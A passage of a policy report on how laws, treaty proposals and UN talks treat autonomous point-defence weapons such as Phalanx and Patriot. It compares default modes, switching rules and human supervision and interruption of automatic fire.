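| Gillibrand | An operator who can stop it before unacceptable damage | Materiel, including crewed vehicles and aircraft | A defined area or asset, for an approved period | Secretary certifies, a senior official approves, Congress gets notice |
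| Beyer | No requirement | "Missiles, munitions, or other weapons"; no target limit for missile defence systems | None | Nobody under the bill |
| Kelly | A person, as "part of the operational design" | "Incoming threats" | None specific to interception | Test director, if the weapon counts as able to work unsupervised |
| Slotkin | A person, at an "appropriate" level | No list | None in the bill itself; a waiver notice must state the area and time frame | Secretary, for waivers only |
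| Schiff, section 4(e) | A human operator | Materiel | Local defence | Senior officials, if civilians or essential infrastructure are in the zone |
| Schiff, section 10(c) | No requirement | Incoming munitions; the clause on drones is unclear | Too little time to authorise each engagement | Testers, but no senior review |
| Coons-Reed | An operator | Materiel | A time-critical or saturation attack, anywhere | No review for exempt weapons |

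None of the bills sets a minimum time that operators must be given to intervene, or a maximum number of weapons that one person may supervise. The Schiff bill comes closest, but it only allows testers to examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement.

### One gun under two bills

Suppose the navy buys a new close-in gun for its destroyers and approves its automatic mode only on the open sea, for up to six hours at a time. A year later, a captain leaves the gun in automatic mode for two days near a busy port, and it fires at a civilian aircraft.

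Under Beyer's bill, the navy would first have to decide whether the gun was designed to intercept weapons. Once the navy decided that it was, the bill would not require it to name a responsible commander or supervise the gun. Leaving the gun on for two days would not break the new law, though it might break the directive, the captain's orders or the law of war. Congress might not learn about the gun's automatic mode until after the accident.

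Under Gillibrand's bill, the defense committees would have received the six-hour limit in writing before the gun went to sea. The captain's decision would have exceeded the approved use, and investigators could have established that from the ship's records without arguing about what "defensive" means. The navy would have had to justify any longer periods it wanted near ports. The bill is less clear about software changes. It requires a certification to list substantial modifications since the previous one, but does not plainly require a new certification each time the navy modifies a gun already in use.

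Conditions can also delay protection that a ship needs quickly. The 30-day notice has no emergency exception, although the bill's separate notice for first deployments does. If an enemy introduced a missile that existing guns could not stop, the navy might have a working replacement but be unable to field it for a month. Beyer's exception avoids that delay, but Gillibrand could also avoid it by letting the secretary certify urgent cases after fielding. Most of her other conditions repeat tests and legal reviews that the directive already requires of exempt guns.

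## Exceptions in treaty proposals and UN talks

Whether a treaty needs an exception for point defence depends on its main rule. If the rule requires a person to decide on every use of force, automatic interception is illegal unless the treaty exempts it. If the rule bans only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, a ship's point-defence gun is already legal, and the question is what limits apply to it. A well-known 2013 proposal had the first kind of rule, while the text that governments have discussed in Geneva is closer to the second.

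### A ban with a narrow exception

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a treaty that would require a responsible person to select the target and decide to engage it each time a robotic weapon used force. The two physicists wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars who want limits on military robots.

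The proposed treaty would exempt "certain strictly defensive systems" when human safety is at stake and human reactions are too slow. These weapons would still count as autonomous, but the treaty would permit them under certain conditions. They must defend a vehicle or place with people in it against incoming projectiles that arrive "in a time too short for human decision and response". An accountable person must supervise the weapon, with as much information and as much time to stop a mistaken engagement as is feasible. The weapon may never engage people by itself.

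Gubrud and Altmann's exception is narrower than the one in the Pentagon's directive, which was then six months old. The directive allows defence against saturation attacks as well as time-critical ones, and it doesn't limit targets to projectiles. Under Gubrud and Altmann's wording, a ship's gun could not fire automatically at a boat or a helicopter.

They also add a condition that the directive lacks. Where a human can react, the weapon should delay firing to allow a human decision, until "imperative safety reasons" require a response. (Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini later made human control the default in a more general scheme.) By the earlier estimates, a gun that detected a subsonic missile on its own radar could wait up to 51 seconds for an order. If no order came, it would fire, with only one chance to hit, so an officer who was still unsure when the time ran out would have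 to actively stop it.

Gubrud and Altmann expected cheating to be easy. Turning a weapon that needs approval into one that doesn't could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software, and they thought it virtually impossible to verify that no such switch existed. Their answer was to check engagements afterwards:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
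2. The state keeps that record. A sealed device, which they call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores the time of the command and a hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash.
3. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about tactics.
4. If an engagement looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

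A second box on the weapon logs the moment it fires. If the command came first, a person could have ordered the shot.

This last check works for weapons that fire on command, but a gun in automatic mode fires without one, so a legal interception would look the same as a violation. Gubrud and Altmann want their safeguards to cover exempt defences too, but inspectors would need to check something else, such as whether a named operator was at the console and how long the gun had waited before firing. Such records would also show how often crews lack the time to approve a shot, a figure navies have not published.

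### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Diplomats call the main alternative the "two-tier approach". The first tier bans weapons that are unacceptable in any circumstances, and the second sets limits on the others. Air defences normally belong in the second tier, so they need no exception, but they have to stay within its limits.

The ICRC favours strict limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a sentence limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", and the first example it gives is a missile. Phalanx could therefore still fire at missiles by itself. The proposal does not name air defence or require defensive use, so it would also let a loitering munition attack a military radar.

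Improvised weapons are harder to fit into this rule. A fishing boat that carries rockets is a military objective only because of how it is being used, and it may later go back to fishing. Under the ICRC's wording, a ship's gun could not engage it automatically. Lawyers could argue either way about a shop-bought drone with a grenade attached. The limit would make little difference to defence against cruise missiles but could matter a great deal to a base whose main threat is cheap drones.

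The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose "target profile" (the pattern the sensors are set to detect) represents people. A gun triggered by an aircraft's speed and course would not break this ban, even if the aircraft had a crew.

The United States and several allies prefer a rule closer to existing law. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons. According to the title, the prohibitions and other measures are "on the basis of international humanitarian law", the formal name for the law of war. Under such a rule, a close-in gun needs no special permission, because a crew can use it lawfully at sea. The commander would remain responsible for each use, much as Schmitt and Thurnher recommend.

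Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants binding rules but has recently concentrated on getting negotiations started. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the UN expert group's text, which neither bans point defence nor exempts it. Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's best-known members, wrote in 2013 that its proposed ban would not cover supervised defences.

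### The expert group's text

Governments have held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty through which states first limited landmines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

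The group worked from a "rolling text" that the chair revised as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited using these weapons without context-appropriate human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has weaker wording. It says that human judgement and control are "needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law, and that states "should" ensure that judgement and control through a list of measures.

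That text does not mention air defence. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Despite the word "lethal", a separate clause keeps weapons in the category even if they are used only to destroy objects. Phalanx in automatic mode appears to fit, because a sailor who watches the console and could press a stop button isn't identifying, selecting or engaging targets. However, a government that wanted to keep its guns out of the category could argue that the sailor is intervening. The Pentagon's definition prevents that argument by expressly including supervised weapons.

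Governments may never need to make that argument, because a reservation attached to the definition says it does not rule out the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. The text names no types, but supervised air defence is an obvious candidate. If states did exclude it, close-in guns would be exempt from every measure in the text, including those their owners could easily meet.

The measures partly resemble the terms of the Pentagon's exemption, but they are looser about supervision because they don't require a person to watch the weapon while it operates. States should put it under a responsible chain of command and ensure that people can deactivate it "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of "and/or", a gun that switched itself off after an hour might comply even with nobody at the console. "Timely" is also undefined.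 If a burst lasts three seconds, a crew that needs five to switch the gun off can stop the next engagement but not the current one.

The limits on scale are more specific and cover the types of targets, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and how many engagements it can carry out by itself. The Pentagon's exemption has no limit on the number of engagements. Such a limit could be useful after a mistake, because a gun that had to stop after two engagements could not shoot at a third friendly aircraft. But it could also leave a ship undefended against the third missile of a salvo. The text sets no numbers, so each navy would choose its own.

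Another measure is to keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" and restrict its targets to "military objects". For a base, the perimeter could follow the flight zones that C-RAM crews already map. A ship moves, so its navy would have to define the perimeter as either a fixed area of sea or a circle around the ship, which would move with it even into a crowded strait.

The December text contains one express exception, which lets states keep a few weapons that cannot be used lawfully, solely for training and for developing countermeasures against them. The exception does not concern interception.

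### What changed in 2026

The group discussed the December text in March. The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July, and the group adopted a final version on 4 September. The ICRC had read the phrase "military objects" as restricting these weapons to military objectives by nature, and it noted that the July draft no longer contained this restriction. Removing it makes little difference to a gun that shoots only at missiles. It matters more if a navy wants the gun to engage civilian boats that an enemy has armed, because the restriction would have been an argument against that use.

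The July draft also required the weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, and their operation to be traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four requirements, along with references to ethics and to design and development. The organization blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

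| Subject | December 2025 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is "needed" | The final text still requires control and judgement |
| Real-time supervision | Not required | No sign that states added it |
| Deactivation | "Timely" switching off, and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists |
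| Type of target | States limit the types, and use is restricted to "military objects" | The July draft had lost the restriction to military objectives by nature |
| Duration, area and number of engagements | States limit all three | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists |
| Predictability and reliability | No express requirement | In the July draft, but cut in September |
| Law that applies | International law, particularly the law of war | The law of war only |

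The chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the adopted text still specifies how people exercise control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript). The limits on duration and area have therefore probably survived in some form.

Losing the predictability requirement would matter less for an older gun, whose speed and course limits are easy to explain, than for a new counter-drone weapon that recognises its targets with machine learning. The text's narrower legal scope, which no longer includes human rights law, affects both. The law of war applies only in armed conflict, so it offers little protection to an airliner that flies past a warship on a peacetime patrol with its guns in automatic mode. Human rights law could cover that case and harm from falling debris.

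### What governments have asked for

In the statements described below, no government asked the expert group for an air-defence exception. Governments that own these weapons instead argued over the general wording, which could make an exception unnecessary.

The clearest example is a US proposal in March. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the US delegation refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought the phrase too weak to protect civilians. It is close to the Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgement, and a captain could meet it by deciding carefully when to switch a gun to automatic. Requiring "control" would at least raise the question of whether anyone could stop the gun in time. The United States may not have had air defence in mind, since the phrase would loosen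 the rules for offensive weapons just as much.

Russia opposes any new limits. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate said Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own "forms and methods" of control. Under that approach, Russia could decide for itself whether having a sailor beside an AK-630 counted as human control.

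At the same meeting China supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that every party could accept, a position compatible with almost any treatment of point defence. India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, while China and Israel abstained. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty in November 2026, though more detailed accounts of the final night mention only Russia and the United States. South Korea, which uses Goalkeeper, put its name to the 2023 draft articles with the United States.

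European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined four other states in proposing treaty negotiations. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that the agreed text was well below Austria's expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. Britain welcomed the text and wanted a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

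Some of the technical disputes would affect point defence directly. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of part of the final session, Britain's delegate asked that states review modifications that have a "material" effect on how a weapon identifies and engages targets. A software update that let a missile-defence gun engage small boats would presumably qualify. Britain also wanted to require simulations only "when necessary". Singapore and Australia wanted to add "adequately" or a similar word before "predictable", since no weapon is perfectly predictable in war.

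At the same session, Ukraine asked for firmer wording, although it faces missiles and drones constantly and so might seem to have the strongest reason to ask for an exception. The draft said that states "should" act against automation bias and bias in data, and Ukraine wanted "must". Its delegate described such action as part of the precautions required "in attack or defense". Ukraine also defended the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, arguing that any responsible user would want that anyway. But it accepted that the right form of human control varies with the circumstances, which could allow automatic fire at a missile seconds away.

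Ukraine's statement suggests that countries under attack will not always want defensive weapons left out of the rules. But the measures in question are about bias and reliability, and nothing in the group's text would have required human approval of each interception. Such a requirement would have been a much harder test of Ukraine's position.

### The November 2026 decision

The expert group's text went to a conference of the CCW's parties in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had expressed support for negotiations by September, and 70 of them were voting parties to the convention. That was a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough to start negotiations.

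*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The proposal contained no specific prohibitions or restrictions, so it left open how to treat point defence. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable with a draft protocol by 2028. A few days after he released his proposal, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

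Delegations then argued mostly over wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes through the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another draft suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

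At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

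That wording does not mention defensive systems or any other type of weapon, but dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" affects whether defensive systems need an exception. If the instrument merely restates the law of war, owners of close-in guns will have no new rule to be exempted from, and the law will continue to treat a defensive shot as an attack. If states do agree on limits, they will have to decide whether to use the reservation in the group's definition to exclude air defence.

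The group decides by consensus, so any state that owns such guns can block limits it dislikes, and any state that objects to a blanket exclusion can block that too. If there is a compromise, it is more likely to be conditional permission, since the group's text already contains the beginnings of suitable conditions.

Løvold argues that governments serious about protecting people will now have to look outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban went outside it in the 1990s and produced a treaty without several of the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include stricter rules than Russia or the United States would accept, but its drafters would still have to decide how to treat point defence. New Zealand, one of the seven states that called for negotiations, is also on Scharre and Horowitz's list of countries with supervised defensive weapons.

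## Keeping the autonomous mode off by default

Governments that permit point defence on conditions could require that, by default, a person order each shot. Someone would then have to switch the weapon to automatic fire, which limits the time during which a machine error can directly cause a shot. The Pentagon's exemption does not include this requirement. It specifies the kind of attack the weapon is meant to stop, but not the mode the weapon must be in before an attack begins.

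### Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, set out a scheme of this kind in 2019. They adapted five levels of control from Noel Sharkey's work:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, but a person must approve the attack.
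4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can veto or abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to the mission's goals, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for all weapons. A military could use a lower level of control only under an exception that states had agreed internationally and written as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would cover the weapon's mission and targets, the surroundings (including whether civilians are present), and any abilities that make the weapon less predictable. The "then" part would state the required level of control.

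Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 4 only for weapons with exclusively defensive functions, and would not accept level 5 at all. Their examples for level 4 are Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS air-defence guns, when these protect occupied sites or vehicles from incoming shells and rockets. Level 3 could be enough for targets that commanders have identified in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. If a weapon loiters, swarms or uses machine learning, that would count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

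The argument for exceptions rather than a single formula is that every formula so far has been too loose or too strict. The Dutch government's approach, which relies on human decisions at the planning stage, would leave a weapon unrestrained once it was in use. A rule requiring the same close control over every weapon could ban Phalanx. Under any exception, a person must still be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, someone must be accountable, and decisions about people's lives must remain with a moral agent.

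This default applies to weapons in general and doesn't determine when a particular gun may use its automatic mode. A Phalanx that qualified for level 4 could stay at that level all year, because the exception depends on the gun's function, not on whether anyone is attacking. Keeping the automatic mode off between attacks requires an additional rule about when the crew may use it.

### The modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

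Phalanx's computer picks the target in both manual and automatic mode. That makes manual mode level 3, so even this more cautious setting would need an exception from Amoroso and Tamburrini's default. The captain decides when to allow automatic fire, under rules that are mostly secret. If Boulanin and Verbruggen are right that close-in guns normally run in the supervised automatic mode, navies already use automatic fire by default.

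The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as an automated system that works "from detection to kill", but Aegis crews reserve fully automatic fire for cruise missiles. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ship combat-system manuals, describes in general terms how crews control this kind of automation. They enter "doctrine", settings that adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats, so the ship's behaviour depends on which entries are active as well as on the position of a switch. The specification also treats manual operation as the basic mode and the automatic and semi-automatic modes as alternates. But it is a guide to organising a manual, so it does not prove that ships at sea start in manual mode.

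More detail is public about Patriot, at least in its early form. The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode (roughly level 2), the computer ranks the most threatening targets in a queue, and an operator must order each engagement, usually following the queue. In automatic mode (level 4), the system works through the queue by itself while operators monitor it and can override it. Operators choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so the rule for switching could differ between units.

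Patriot also has separate automatic and manual modes for identifying aircraft. The Patriot manual describes the automatic mode as preferable because it is faster and more consistent when the criteria are right. In that mode, the computer gives each track points for and against being friendly, then labels it accordingly. A crew in semi-automatic mode may therefore order every shot but rely on a label that no person chose, so a default that covers only the order to fire leaves much of the judgement to the computer.

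### What a switching rule has to settle

A rule for using the automatic mode must specify who may switch it on and what evidence of an attack they need. The two are connected because stronger evidence usually arrives later, leaving less time to reach a senior officer.

Suppose a crew needs ten seconds to report a threat, get a decision and change the mode. By the earlier estimates, a subsonic missile detected by Phalanx's own radar leaves 51 seconds, which is plenty. A supersonic one leaves 14, which is just enough if the officer on watch has the authority to decide, but probably not if someone has to wake the captain. A subsonic missile first seen at 6 km leaves nine seconds, so the crew would change the mode too late.

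A crew that has ten seconds to switch modes could usually approve the shot instead. Against a single missile, keeping the autonomous mode off by default therefore works best if the crew can switch it on before the gun's own radar detects anything, for example because another ship has reported a launch. The Red Sea destroyers detected ballistic missiles one to two minutes away, so their crews had time to change modes. Switching late is more useful against a salvo, because the crew only has to switch once to cover every missile in it.

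The rule should also limit the automatic mode to the directions and targets that the evidence supports. A report of cruise missiles from the coast does not justify firing automatically at a helicopter coming from the open sea. Patriot's battalion staff enter the areas, defended assets and identification criteria before operations begin, so some of these limits can be set in advance. But Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. If he is right, the crew must set the limits correctly before switching to automatic mode, because it has little chance to refine them afterwards.

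Finally, the rule needs a time limit and a way to return the weapon to its default. An officer can order the return, but a tired crew may forget. A timer avoids this problem, but it could run out just as a missile arrives, so it should warn the crew beforehand and never interrupt an engagement. Losing the operator, or the link to a remote one, is also a good reason to return the weapon to its default.

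Such a rule might let the officer on watch switch Phalanx to automatic after a confirmed launch, but only towards the coast, only against objects faster than 200 metres per second, and only for 20 minutes unless the officer renews the order. The minimum speed would exclude slow drones and light aircraft. The crew would have to approve each shot at those, but would normally have time to do so.

### What holds the default in place

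A default can be built into the hardware, set in software, or established only by doctrine, meaning the military's orders and procedures. The difference matters most when a commander wants to change the default quickly.

Patriot's launchers have a hardware safeguard, a key-type switch that puts the launcher under remote control. The launcher crew turns it after finishing its preparations and getting the commander's permission, and then has one minute to get at least 90 metres away. The switch protects people near the launcher, but it stays on during operations, so it doesn't keep the automatic mode off. A similar key for the automatic mode would be easy to inspect and hard to turn by accident, but it would take longer to use.

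The wrong default can also be built into the hardware. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement in 2007 to modify existing missiles so that a person could select the target by laser.

Software defaults are much quicker to change. Operators can select a different Patriot mode at the console, and a ship's crew can enter new doctrine. This helps when a real attack begins, but it also means a small change can have large effects. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* adds that frequent software updates to naval combat systems can require crews to retrain. After an update, a crew may no longer know what "automatic" does.

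When doctrine alone keeps the autonomous mode off, the weapon is still technically able to attack by itself. Just Security reports that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, and its main example is Anduril's Altius drone. Operators make the final decision on each Altius attack, although Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator only "on the loop". Just Security attributes the operators' control to the system's design as well as to operating procedure, so the Altius may not depend on doctrine alone.

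Patriot, a defensive weapon, started with the same kind of default as the Altius attack drone but later lost it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Developers had included the mode because it was available from Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles, and because it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for semi-automatic engagement. Hawley writes that the Army was satisfied with the results, grew complacent, and then came to rely on the automatic mode more than was warranted. In 1992 he urged officials to be cautious about using it, without success.

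The Army had a good reason to use automatic fire against Scuds, but it made a mistake by also relying on it where friendly aircraft were flying. It was able to abandon the original default without rebuilding the weapon or changing a law.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon carries out a "lethal engagement". The bills in Congress set no such minimum. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt as a category. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the legal baseline, so that the military has to justify removing the person.

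ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people can understand a situation. It says that people can't form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds little. One of the studies it cites is of drivers of automated cars. Its result may be too optimistic for air-defence operators, who have to interpret a symbol on a screen and may need to check it against flight plans or radio calls. ARI accepts that five seconds is the low end of what is workable and that operators also need training and a clear display.

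The proposal is unclear about what happens if five seconds pass without an answer. If the weapon holds fire, the law requires human approval. If it fires, the person has only a veto, and the law just adds a delay to an autonomous weapon. ARI calls the proposal a "Human in the Loop Delay Minima" and says it would restrict fully autonomous functions to semi-autonomous ones. This suggests that the weapon would need approval to fire, but that requirement would have to be explicit in a statute.

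The exemption for defence is broader than the time pressure justifies. Six of the seven threats in the earlier table leave at least nine seconds for a human decision, but exempting the whole category would free Phalanx from the minimum in all seven cases, including the slow drone. Congress could instead exempt only attacks that leave less than five seconds. The gun's computer already tracks distance and speed, so it could estimate the time left for each target, though inaccurate tracking would make the estimate wrong.

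Vehicle protection systems would still need a full exemption. For salvos, the law would have to let one five-second decision cover a group of targets. Congress would also have to define "lethal". If it means likely to kill someone, a shot at an uncrewed missile may not qualify as lethal. The exemption would then matter mainly for crewed aircraft and boats, which usually leave more time to decide.

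### Where the default breaks down

If a rule allows automatic fire whenever an attack is possible, the exception can last for a whole deployment. TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* reports that one Patriot battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. It may have spent little of that time in automatic mode, but an attack was possible throughout. Making the authorisation expire every 12 hours would not help much, because an officer would renew it about 1,000 times in 500 days and would probably stop thinking about each renewal. Requiring evidence of a particular attack is a better limit, although crews would switch to automatic mode later, and sometimes too late.

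Crews can also lose track of which mode is on. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, commanders put launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

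The standby setting was a makeshift default that locked the launcher but left the automatic mode on. One order therefore both prepared the weapon and allowed it to fire. Returning the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher was put on standby would be safer, because preparing the launcher and permitting automatic fire would then take two separate orders.

The military's reaction to the second shootdown shows that a default can also be too strict. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing even in self-defence without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the restriction in effect made Patriot unusable.

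Even a well-designed switch depends on the person using it. A general who asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews have to decide whether to change modes in that last minute. They get more practice at making decisions if the system waits for them by default than if they spend long periods watching it operate. But real attacks are rare, and Hawley doubts that simulators can fully prepare crews for extreme situations.

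It is hard for outsiders to find out whether a military keeps to its default. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the automated features of 28 air-defence systems. Such a list can show that a weapon has an automatic mode, but not how often crews use it. The same is true of the declarations Amoroso and Tamburrini want, in which states would tell each other which weapons depart from the default and under which exception.

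Inspecting the software would not prove that a crew keeps the autonomous mode off either, because the crew can change the settings after the inspectors leave. The engagement records that Gubrud and Altmann propose would help only after a weapon had fired. A log of every mode change, with the time, the officer and the reason, would also cover the much longer periods when no weapon is fired. Navies would be reluctant to share such a log, since it would show an enemy when their ships expected an attack.

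## Supervising and interrupting the weapon

Once a weapon is in its autonomous mode, the main remaining safeguard is a person who can watch and stop it. Under the Department of Defense directive, this person must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. The directive counts jamming, decoys, lost communications and human error as failures, as well as malfunctions, so a stop button that works only when the rest of the system does would not meet this requirement.

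### What the supervisor needs

Operators need enough information to disagree with the system. The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, which shows the system's status and clearly separates what the system will do from what the operator must do. Bode and Watts (2021) set a higher standard in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They think operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's choice. A symbol marked "hostile" shows only the computer's conclusion. To challenge it, a Phalanx operator would need to know that the gun classifies objects by speed and course, and that a friendly helicopter is due back from that direction.

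The operator also needs enough intervention time, which is the time between when the operator can first see what the weapon will do and the last moment anyone can stop it. This can be much shorter than the time available for approving a shot. Phalanx's radar detects a subsonic missile at about 18.5 km, roughly 49 seconds before the gun opens fire at 3.7 km. If the console gave only two seconds' warning that the gun would fire, the intervention time would be two seconds. Designers can therefore lengthen the intervention time, without a better radar, by showing the operator earlier which object the gun will engage.

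The stop command then has to reach the weapon. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that the supervised weapons then in use were on ships, bases and vehicles with people present. Their controls were hardwired, and the crew could physically disable a weapon if its software failed. A remote supervisor can act only through a communications link and the software, so an enemy who hacked the system might make the weapon fire wrongly while blocking the stop command. The uncrewed boats that the Pentagon added to its exemptions in 2023 have nobody aboard to cut the power.

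Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. Scharre calls a system "fail-safe" if it stops attacking new targets and "fail-deadly" if it keeps attacking them. Under a middle setting, "fail-dangerous", an uncrewed vehicle may use limited force to defend itself but otherwise attacks only targets that people have already authorised. That setting would suit a gun on a drone boat, since an enemy could otherwise disarm the boat by jamming its link. But nobody would be supervising the gun while the link was down, so a navy probably could not rely on an exemption for supervised weapons.

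Finally, the operator must have authority to stop the weapon without asking. Attitudes to blame may matter as much as formal permission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An unsure operator who does nothing keeps a weapon that needs approval from firing, but lets a weapon in automatic mode fire. Orders that protect anyone who stops a weapon in good faith could reduce the pressure to let it fire.

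### Four kinds of interruption

A supervisor might stop the whole automatic mode, a single engagement before the weapon fires, a burst or salvo in progress, or a missile in flight. Which of these the supervisor can stop depends partly on whether the weapon is a gun or a missile launcher.

| What the supervisor stops | Close-in gun | Interceptor missile |
|---|---|---|
| The whole automatic mode | Possible, and prevents later bursts | Possible, and prevents later launches |
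| One engagement before firing | Possible if the intervention time is long enough | Possible on the same condition |
| A burst or salvo in progress | Possible, but shells already fired keep going | Possible for missiles still in the launcher |
| A round or missile in flight | Impossible | Possible only with a working link and a missile built to obey an abort command |

Switching off the autonomous mode is the simplest way to interrupt the weapon, but during an attack it leaves the ship exposed until the crew can take over by hand. If the operator can also cancel a single engagement, they can spare a friendly helicopter while the gun keeps firing at missiles, so they don't have to choose between protecting the helicopter and protecting the ship.

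Being able to stop a missile in flight can give its operators more time to decide. Scharre describes a 1999 American attack in Serbia in which an F-15E crew steered an AGM-130 missile towards a suspected radar site. The picture from the missile became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted the missile into an empty field.

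The AGM-130 was a ground-attack weapon that a person guided throughout its flight, so the case does not show that crews can divert interceptors. If an interceptor had an abort command and took ten seconds to reach its target, the crew could have almost ten more seconds to intervene.

### When the weapon is faster than the operator

Suppose an operator needs four seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, but the weapon fires two seconds after it displays the target. The stop command comes two seconds too late to prevent the first shot. The operator may still be able to prevent the next one, depending on how fast the weapon fires:

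shots before the stop = 1 + (reaction time − time from display to first shot) ÷ time between shots

The formula rounds the division down and applies only when the operator is too slow to veto the first shot. A launcher that fires every five seconds would launch one missile before the stop, and one that fires every 1.5 seconds would launch two. If the operator needed another ten seconds to get an officer's permission, even the slower launcher would fire three.

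If a Phalanx fired a three-second burst of 225 rounds, the stop command would arrive after about 150 of them. That might be too late for the aircraft in the line of fire, but it would protect the next aircraft.

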